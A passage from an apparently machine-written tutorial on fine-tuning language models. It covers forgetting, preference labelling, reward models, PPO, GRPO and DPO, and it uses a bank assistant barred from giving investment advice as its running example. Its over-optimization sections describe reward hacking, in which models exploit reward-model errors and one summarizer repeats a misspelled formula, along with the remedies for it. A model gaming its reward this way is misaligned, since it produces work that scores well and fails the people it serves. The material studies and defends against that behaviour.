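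Later work suggests the slogan is too strong. Ren and colleagues also found weak transfer after one pass over their reasoning data, but after eight passes the larger models had improved at coding and science despite training only on mathematics. They also compared supervised tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same model, questions and number of updates, and supervised tuning did better on all five reasoning tests. These results show that good examples, repeated enough times, can teach a model more than the answers themselves. They don't establish a general advantage for either method, because the two runs used different amounts of computing and reinforcement learning depends heavily on reward design.

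### Which method forgets more

The evidence on forgetting favours reinforcement learning more clearly. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then tested them on the other tasks, including safety. Reinforcement learning improved the trained task with no noticeable loss on the others. Supervised tuning that reached similar scores caused much larger losses, and lowering the learning rate reduced both the losses and the improvement on the trained task. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found that already tuned reasoning models lost a negligible amount of instruction-following ability when trained further with reinforcement learning.

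This is surprising given what the two methods minimize. If $\pi^*$ is the ideal distribution of answers and $\pi_\theta$ the model's own, then

$$\text{supervised tuning: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\qquad\text{reinforcement learning: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Supervised tuning averages over the ideal answers, so it penalizes the model for missing any of them. Reinforcement learning averages over the model's own answers, so the model could end up giving only one kind of good answer. Chen and colleagues simulated both methods with bell curves. When a single curve represented the whole model, the model forgot slightly more with reinforcement learning. When one curve represented old knowledge and another the new task, reinforcement learning moved the new curve and left the old one almost intact, while supervised tuning pulled probability away from the old one. A language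 model that already has many abilities is probably closer to the second simulation.

Shenfeld and colleagues found a measure that predicts the damage. They compared the original model $\pi_0$ with the tuned model $\pi$ on prompts from the new task $\tau$:

$$\text{forgetting}\approx f\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big)$$

This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. The bank can compute it on its own customer questions without testing every ability the model might lose. It can warn of forgetting but can't replace those tests, because it leaves 29% of the variation in language models unexplained.

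Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than ordinary supervised tuning, apparently because it trains on answers the model already gives with some probability and so tends to find a solution close to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues found that making bad answers less likely did not explain why old abilities survived. In their image experiment, supervised tuning on labels chosen to keep the model as close as possible to the original caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

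That suggests a less demanding remedy. Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the training data, kept the correct ones and trained on those, which greatly reduced forgetting. Generating answers only once, before training, was not enough. For the bank, this means preferring the model's own answers to a compliance officer's when both follow the rule.

Reinforcement learning also has drawbacks. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) cites evidence that it can narrow the range of a model's behaviour and make some tasks interfere with others. It also requires the model to produce the desired behaviour at least occasionally, so that there is something to reward. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that supplied examples can introduce behaviour that a model wouldn't yet produce reliably on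 its own. If the bank's assistant almost never declines to recommend a fund, it needs examples of declining before a reward can make that answer more common.

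## Collecting preferences and training a reward model

Once the bank's assistant at least sometimes declines to recommend a fund, the bank can reward that answer, but it needs a way to decide when to give the reward. Preference tuning starts by recording people's judgements, because people can usually recognize a recommendation and a simple program can't do so reliably.

### Why people compare answers

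Judging answers is easier than writing them, and according to Lambert this is true of models as well as people. Automatic measures of text quality are a poor substitute for such judgments. Before Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model on human comparisons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, developers often judged summaries by ROUGE, which counts the words a text shares with a reference. By that measure, "we recommend our share fund" and "we do not recommend our share fund" are nearly the same answer.

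Labellers could instead mark each answer out of ten, but two people may give the same answer different marks, and standards drift over a long session. A comparison needs no common scale, though it carries less information because it shows only which answer the labeller thought was better, not how good either one is. If both answers state the wrong penalty, the data still includes a preference for one of them.

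### Which answers to put side by side

For each prompt, the developer samples two or more answers. Lambert advises sampling them from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models tend to answer differently and the reward model will later score the trained model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine answers at once and had them rank the whole set. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so a labeller who ranks nine answers provides 36 comparisons after reading the prompt once.

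The answers also have to differ in the respect that matters, because labelling can't reveal a preference between two kinds of answer if one of them never appears. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) sampled sets of four answers to everyday prompts and checked which values they expressed. Only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values. When they asked one model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

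The bank could have this problem with its investment rule. If the assistant breaks the rule in one answer out of fifty, the reward model will learn about tone from most pairs. Lambert's remedy for instructions of this kind is to prompt the model once with the constraint and once without it, then pair the two answers under the prompt that includes the constraint. The bank would put the rule in the system prompt for only one of the two answers. Somebody still has to read both, since the answer sampled without the rule may happen to comply.

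### The labelling guide and the labellers

The labelling guide defines what "better" means, and what it leaves out also affects labellers' choices. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a summarisation task in which researchers asked labellers only to ensure accuracy. The labellers preferred sentences copied whole from the source text, which are always accurate, so the model learned to copy.

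For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues defined helpful, truthful and harmless answers with examples and explained what to do when these aims conflict. They had labellers put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. For borderline cases, labellers in the evaluation were told to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That would be a bad test for the bank, because many customers would be glad of a tip about a share fund. The bank's guide has to rank an answer containing a recommendation below one without, however pleasant it is. It should also warn against rewarding flattery and length, which labellers tend to like.

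Labellers usually record how strong the preference is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used six grades, ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and a seventh option for pairs in which neither answer was valid. Labellers also had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. The bank could use the seventh option to throw out pairs in which both answers break a rule.

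Quality control starts with hiring. Ouyang and colleagues selected contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on rankings and on which texts were sensitive. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code. Three to five people judged each pair, and the team kept the three judgements closest to one another, dropping the pair if even those were far apart. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits, because labellers' standards change over time.

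Buying all this from a vendor is expensive. Lambert prices a smaller contract at about $500,000, with weekly batches over six weeks, and expects much of the early batches to be unusable. A bank with one narrow rule will probably do better with a few of its own compliance staff.

### How far labellers agree

Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another on about three-quarters of comparisons. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed slightly more often, so screening did not visibly improve agreement. *TaP* (2025) measured agreement among both people and models on 300 prompts. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, asked ten people to repeat their own comparisons after three days.

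| Who judged the same pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT labellers, screened | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT labellers, not screened | 77.3% |
| OpenAI researchers, on summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | about 73% |
| People in *TaP* | nearly 80% |
| Language models in *TaP* | above 90% |
| The same person, three days apart (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 68.0% |

Choosing at random would give 50%. The last row rests on only 75 comparisons about a rather personal matter, but it suggests that some disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency. Labellers who had found one answer much better chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for slight preferences.

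Wang and colleagues report a much higher figure, a weighted kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1, and the weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. They calculated the figure after removing outlying judgements and disputed pairs, so it describes the cleaned dataset and isn't comparable with the figures in the table.

Cleaning the labels can discard useful information. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many annotations record no real preference, and that training on the majority label hides which judgements people contested. This objection is strongest for matters of taste. Disagreement over a written rule is useful because it shows where the rule is unclear. If two compliance officers differ over whether "many customers also look at our share fund" is a recommendation, the bank should settle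 the point in the guide before collecting more labels.

### Whose preferences the data record

Nineteen of InstructGPT's labellers answered a survey about themselves. About three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. To test whether the reward model depended on which labellers it learned from, Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the fifth group. The small drop suggests that one contractor can be swapped for another with little effect, but it is little evidence of how well the models would predict the choices of people who would never take such a job, including many of the bank's older customers.

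Later datasets draw on more people. Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 labellers from 77 countries and regions. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in samples representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among answers to 20 everyday prompts. The team placed people's choices and the answers of 21 language models on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern for security to self-expression. People in every country spread widely over both scales. The models' English answers clustered towards the secular and self-expressive ends, and matched only 41% of the human scores. That share is uncertain because a language model placed the answers on the scales, with an accuracy of 80% to 91%, but the clustering is clear.

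The bank's compliance staff should judge whether an answer counts as a recommendation. They are probably poor judges of whether a worried customer will understand it, so a sample of customers could label that instead.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model has to turn these choices into a number for each answer. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a positive strength $s$ and assumes that the chance of answer A beating answer B is A's share of their combined strength:

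$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}$$

A neural network can more easily produce a score $r$ that may be negative, so let $s=e^{r}$. Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

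$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\ln\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

Developers usually build the reward model from an instruction-tuned language model by replacing its last layer, which scores every possible next token, with one that outputs a single score for the whole answer. The reward model can be much smaller than the model it is used to train. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train models with up to 175 billion, partly because training larger reward models was unstable.

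Answer A to the early-closure question gives only the published penalty, and answer B adds the tip about a share fund. The untrained reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.2, so the difference is 1.0 and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is $\sigma(1.0)=73.1\%$.

| Labeller's choice | Probability the model gave it | Loss | Size of the push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.269 |
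| B | 26.9% | 1.313 | 0.731 |

Training moves the scores slightly further apart if the labeller chose A, but pushes them the other way nearly three times as hard if the labeller chose B. A careless label can therefore undo the effect of more than one good label.

The probabilities and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same results as 1.2 and 0.2. This is why Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero. The data also contain no comparisons between answers to different prompts, so scores of 1.2 for an answer about penalties and 0.9 for an answer about savings don't show that the first answer is better.

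A large score difference does not mean that the lower-scoring response has a serious fault. If 73.1% of labellers prefer A, the loss for that pair is lowest when A's score is 1 higher than B's. If all of them prefer A, a larger difference always lowers the loss, whether B contains an investment tip or a spelling mistake. In Llama 2, Meta tried to add information about severity by requiring a wider margin for stronger preferences. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement had shrunk as the data grew.

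The formula also assumes that everyone's preferences fit the same scale. If A beats B 73.1% of the time and B beats C equally often, A must beat C 88.1% of the time. When two groups of customers want opposite things, the formula averages their preferences into a weak one.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs of ranked answers together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the same answers appeared in different pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together and averaging their losses.

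### Labels from another model

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a comparison costs $1 or more from a person, sometimes above $10, and under a cent from a language model. For 10,000 comparisons, the bank would pay at least $10,000 if people made them and less than $100 if a model did.

The practice began with Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. Anthropic wrote a list of principles, called the constitution. To make examples for instruction tuning, a model answered a prompt, then repeatedly criticized its answer using a principle from the list and rewrote it. To make preference data, a model received a prompt, some principles and two answers, and chose the answer that fitted the principles better. A reward model then learned from these choices as it would from human ones. People still chose the principles but no longer had to judge each pair.

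Models are also more consistent than people. In *TaP*, they agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, and with human labellers about 80% to 90% of the time. But agreement among models is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because models trained on similar data may share mistakes. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and model labels the reverse. Collecting more labels averages out noise but reinforces bias. One such bias is self-preference. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4, the judge behind several popular datasets, preferred its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it.

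Combining human and model labels can work better than using either alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested several labelling methods against a set of carefully checked human labels. A language model guided by human judgements on similar examples matched those labels more closely than unaided models or ordinary human labelling did. Lambert likewise suggests starting with model labels and sending the difficult cases to people. At the bank, a model could label the clear cases, and a compliance officer could label every pair in which an answer mentions an investment. The officer should also check a random sample of the model's labels, since a biased model won't flag its own errors.

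### Rubrics

A judge that picks the better of two answers can pick for any reason. A rubric narrows this by listing what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain, and a model then checks each item. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses the result directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, with no comparisons. With $k$ criteria, weights $w_j$ and checks $c_j$ that return 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a simple version is

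$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j}$$

A rubric with a single criterion that a program can check is the same as a verifiable reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes research in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

For the early-closure question, the bank might give 5 points for stating the correct penalty, 5 for making no recommendation and 1 for plain language. A correct, readable answer that also recommends a fund would then score 6 out of 11, or 0.55, which is too high for an answer the policy forbids. Some rubrics mark certain items as hard rules and the others as principles, and the bank could set the reward to zero whenever an answer breaks a hard rule.

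A rubric lists the criteria for a reward, so a compliance officer can read and correct them. Rubrics take more work to prepare than a general instruction to a judge, because developers usually have a model write a new one for each prompt. A model also has to decide whether each criterion is met, so its biases still affect the reward, although they have less influence on a question like "does this answer recommend an investment?" than on "which answer is better?"

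### Testing a reward model

The obvious test is to hold back some labelled pairs and count how often the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. Disagreement among labellers limits this accuracy. If any two labellers agree 72.6% of the time, as in InstructGPT, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match an individual labeller at most about 84% of the time.

*RewardBench* (2024) turned this into a public test with prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. It soon lost its value. Wang and colleagues note that the best models passed 95%. They also note that in the mathematics questions, the chosen and rejected answers marked their final results differently, so a reward model could score well by recognizing the format. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated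 with worse results after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six areas (factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic), the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The sixth area, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

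Models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. The best model in the 2025 paper, a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1%. It beat much larger general-purpose models acting as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. It scored 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. That low score matters to the bank because its rules are also precise instructions.

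Whether such a score predicts the final assistant's quality depends on how the developer uses the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several answers and the software keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models and 16 answers per prompt, and RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers kept.

The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. The team used 17 reward models to train the instruction-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B, which started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 led to similar results, close to the 60.3 that the same model had reached with DPO. A very low RewardBench 2 score signalled poor results, but above that level a higher score made little difference.

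The origin of the reward model mattered more. Results fell sharply when it came from a different model family than the model being trained, or had learned from different kinds of prompts, even if it ranked near the top of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a leading reward model rather than download the model itself. The bank should build its reward model from the same model as its assistant and test it on its own comparisons. The most useful comparisons pair a clumsy answer that follows the rule with a warm, well-written one that breaks it, because reinforcement learning will train the assistant to exploit any case in which the reward model scores the second higher.

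## Reinforcement learning against the reward model

The bank can now train its assistant on the reward model's scores. The objective usually also includes the KL penalty, because those scores may be badly wrong for answers unlike the ones in the reward model's training comparisons.

### The objective

Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the assistant gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ the reference model's probability for the same answer, and $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, write the standard objective as

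$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score of the answers the assistant writes itself. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows quickly if the assistant often gives answers that the reference model almost never would. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

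In practice, the software subtracts $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each answer's score. An answer that is ten times as likely as it was under the reference model loses $2.3\beta$ points. Stiennon and colleagues used this penalty to discourage the model from settling on one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

### The best possible model

This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the terms combine into

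$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

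Suppose a customer asks where to put spare savings, and the assistant has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Score | Best model, $\beta=1$ | Best model, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment advice | 0.6 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Blanket refusal | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Published terms, with a referral to an adviser | 0.1 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.79 |

With $\beta=1$, the formula multiplies the reference probabilities by 1, 1.65 and 7.39. The products are 0.60, 0.49 and 0.74, and dividing by their sum, 1.83, gives the fourth column. With these new probabilities, all three answers have the same score after the penalty, about 0.61, so shifting more probability between them would not raise the average score.

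Halving $\beta$ nearly doubles the share of good answers, but the forbidden answer still appears 9% of the time because the reference model gives it so often. At $\beta=0.25$ its share falls to 0.2%. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

### The training loop

No one can compute $Z$ for a real assistant, because it sums over every possible answer. Training approaches the solution by repeating four steps:

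1. **Sample.** The assistant writes one or more answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. **Score.** The reward model scores the answers, and the reference model supplies the probabilities for the penalty.
3. **Compute advantages.** The advantage $A$ is how much better an answer, or a token in it, turned out than expected.
4. **Update.** The algorithm changes the weights $\theta$ in proportion to $A\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

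Using raw scores in step 3 would give the same average update direction but make individual updates much noisier. Lambert also advises scoring only finished answers and penalizing answers that hit the length limit, since a reward model's score for an unfinished answer is unpredictable.

### PPO: a value model and clipping

OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for its summarization work and InstructGPT. In this field, "policy" means the model being trained, not company policy.

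PPO estimates the expected score with a value model, another language model that predicts, after each token, how well the finished answer will score. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the change in that prediction. Suppose the assistant has listed the savings rates correctly and the value model predicts 1.5. The assistant then starts the sentence "Many customers choose our share fund", and the prediction drops to 0.2 after the first word. That word gets an advantage of −1.3, while the tokens that stated the rates keep their positive advantages. PPO usually combines these changes over several tokens.

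Writing answers is slow, so developers often take several update steps on the same batch. After the first step, the assistant is no longer quite the model that wrote the answers. PPO tracks this with the ratio $\rho$ of a token's current probability to its probability when the assistant wrote it, and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

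where clip holds $\rho$ within the given limits. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, take a token that had a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, PPO stops pushing once the probability passes 0.12. If the advantage is negative, it stops below 0.08. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum leaves the full correction in force.

Clipping limits how much one batch can change the probability, but ten batches that each raised it by 20% would take it from 0.10 to 0.62. The KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference model.

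### GRPO: a group average

The value model takes up memory and is hard to train well. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company also used for R1, does without it. The assistant writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the group provides the expected score:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

For a group of four answers to the savings question, the mean score is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.82:

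| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Investment advice | 0 | −0.76 |
| Investment advice, worded differently | 0 | −0.76 |
| Blanket refusal | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| Published terms, with a referral | 2 | 1.68 |

The refusal scores better than the advice but below the group's average, so training makes it slightly less likely. In a group of three pieces of advice and one refusal, the refusal would have had an advantage of 1.73. The reference model gives the published terms only 10% of the time, so about 66% of groups of four would contain no answer that gives them, and many of those groups would train the assistant to refuse. With groups of 16, as in DeepSeek's run, about 19% would contain none.

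GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the assistant states the right rates and then wrongly recommends a fund, training makes both sentences less likely, and only comparison with many other answers shows which one lowered the reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate trivial differences. Scores of 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 give the last answer an advantage of −1.73, although it is practically as good as the others. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. As Lambert points out, this gives less weight to hard prompts on which only one or two answers succeed, and those prompts may be the most useful.

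### How over-optimization was found

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues showed how well this method can work and how it fails. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and asked people to compare the results with summaries by the posts' authors. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate examples. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback did better still. Its summaries were longer, which explained about a third of its lead over imitation, but people still preferred them about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

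The team then trained a series of models against one earlier reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavier training the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. One of the most heavily trained models wrote nearly every summary to the same misspelled formula, which included the phrase "stubbornly postponees" and ended in "pls halp".

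This is the reward hacking that DeepSeek ran into with R1, also called over-optimization. Measuring it with people is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stand in for them. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimized against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

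$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

which rises, peaks at $\ln d=a/b-1$ and then falls. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies barely beat chance. A larger assistant did not over-optimize more than a small one.

Random errors in the scores can't fully explain the fall in quality. If the proxy score were the true score plus well-behaved noise, choosing high scores would partly select for errors that inflate the score, so quality would rise more slowly than predicted, but it would still rise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes a more serious problem. Training keeps producing new answers for the reward model to score, and these may be unlike any in the comparisons it learned from.

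Suppose the reference model replies to the savings question with a page of empty reassurance once in 10,000 times, and the reward model mistakenly scores that reply 10. According to the formula, the best model by this objective would give that reply 55% of the time at $\beta=1$.

### What later work changed

Newer kinds of reward are also prone to over-optimization. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained on medical questions with rubric rewards. Its score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while its score on the training rubric rose to 72%. A bank that replaces its reward model with a rubric still has to check for over-optimization.

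A more accurate judge isn't necessarily safer to train against. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but training with the judges that answered at once produced better story-writing models in seven of eight matched settings. In one run with a reasoning judge, the story-writing model's rating from a larger gold judge rose to 803 and then fell to 501. The two kinds of judge also had different training, so reasoning may not be the cause, and the gold judge is itself a model. The results are still a good reason to try a reward model in a short training run before trusting its test score.

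The biggest change concerns the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping early: it limited how far the model moved but gave no better quality at a given distance. They warned that this might depend on their settings. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied early stopping to every run in one experiment and still found a benefit. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4.1 nano, which had also supplied the preferences, preferred to reference answers:

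| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| With KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| With KL penalty and reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| With gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Reference resets periodically replace the reference model with the current assistant, which lets the assistant move further from its starting point. Gradient regularization drops the KL penalty and instead penalizes steep gradients, which steers training towards weights where a small change barely affects the score. The idea is that a very sharp peak in the score is often a mistake by the reward model. The method offers no protection against mistakes that form broad, flat peaks.

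A KL penalty is more useful when the assistant can easily exploit the reward. On school mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty reached 72.9% when a program checked the answers, and adding one made almost no difference. When a small language model judged the answers instead, accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% without a penalty, but reached 55.5% with one. In line with these results, Olmo 3 and GLM-4.5 dropped the penalty for automatic checks, whereas Lambert reports that most RLHF still uses one. The bank could probably do without the KL penalty when training only on published penalties, but should keep it when a reward model judges investment advice.

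### Which curves to watch, and when to stop

A rising reward-model score shows only that the optimizer is working. The bank should plot it next to a measure that training doesn't optimize. One inexpensive option is to split the comparisons in half, train a reward model on each half, and train the language model against only one. Lambert shows a 2022 run of this kind in which gains on the reward model used for training stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples. But both halves come from the same labellers and share their biases, so people still need to read some of the answers.

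Several other curves can give an earlier warning:

- The KL divergence from the reference model should grow gradually. A very large value can mean a bug or a broken model.
- Average answer length matters because reward models often favour long answers. In tests by Stiennon and colleagues, one with 6.7 billion parameters preferred an improved summary that was also shorter only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people.
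- The gradient norm, which measures how steep the objective is, rose in one of Ackermann and colleagues' runs just as true accuracy began to fall.
- The share of answers that recommend an investment needs a curve of its own, because an average quality score can hide it.

The bank should save the model at regular intervals and keep the version with the best independent results, which may come well before the last. Small dips don't mean much. If compliance staff compare 200 answers with the starting model's and prefer 60% of them, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a fall to 57% could easily be chance. The bank should stop training when these results decline steadily over several checks while the learned score rises. Before release, the chosen version also needs the held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends, because the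 bank has already used its regular checks to choose it.

### What the remedies buy

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues for combining remedies, because optimizing less aggressively doesn't fix an unreliable reward, and a better-shaped reward can still fail if the model is optimized against it hard enough.

A larger $\beta$ protects against the reward model's mistakes but also preserves the reference model's mistakes. In the savings example, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 cuts the empty reassurance from 55% to about 1%, but the assistant then gives investment advice 47% of the time and the published terms only 21%. The better fix is to improve the reference model first. If instruction tuning had swapped the starting probabilities, with 0.6 for the published terms and 0.1 for the advice, the same $\beta$ of 2 would produce the published terms 77% of the time and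 the advice 5%.

Extra labels of the same kind buy less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows. If this holds for the bank, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons justifies raising $K$ by only about 2.3 and increases the possible gain by about 12%. The team tested the law on best-of-N sampling and on reweighting a fixed set of answers, so it is only a rough guide for PPO or GRPO.

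New labels on the assistant's latest answers are more useful because they cover the kinds of answers it has learned to give. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimization shrank with each round of new labels and retraining, though the improvement levelled off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original model was most reliable. But Gauthier and colleagues show that retraining only on the current assistant's answers can reinforce the reward model's errors if the assistant exploits them. This was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent what people wanted. Stiennon and colleagues retrained on all the comparisons they had collected so far, including summaries from several other sources, and the bank should do the same.

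*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) addresses the problem with several reward models, which help when they make different mistakes. If three of them score the empty reassurance 10, 1 and 0, the average is still 3.7, well above the 2 for a good answer. Taking the lowest score gives 0 and removes the incentive. This requires running three models on every answer, and the more cautious reward may undervalue good but unusual replies. If all three models learned from comparisons in which no labeller saw an empty reassurance, they may all score it 10, and only new labels will correct them.

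## Direct preference optimization and the choice of method

Training with PPO keeps up to four models in memory: the assistant, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. DPO needs only the first two. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* by taking the formula that gives the best possible model for a given reward and solving it for the reward.

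### How the reward model disappears

That formula gives the best model's probabilities once the scores are known. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

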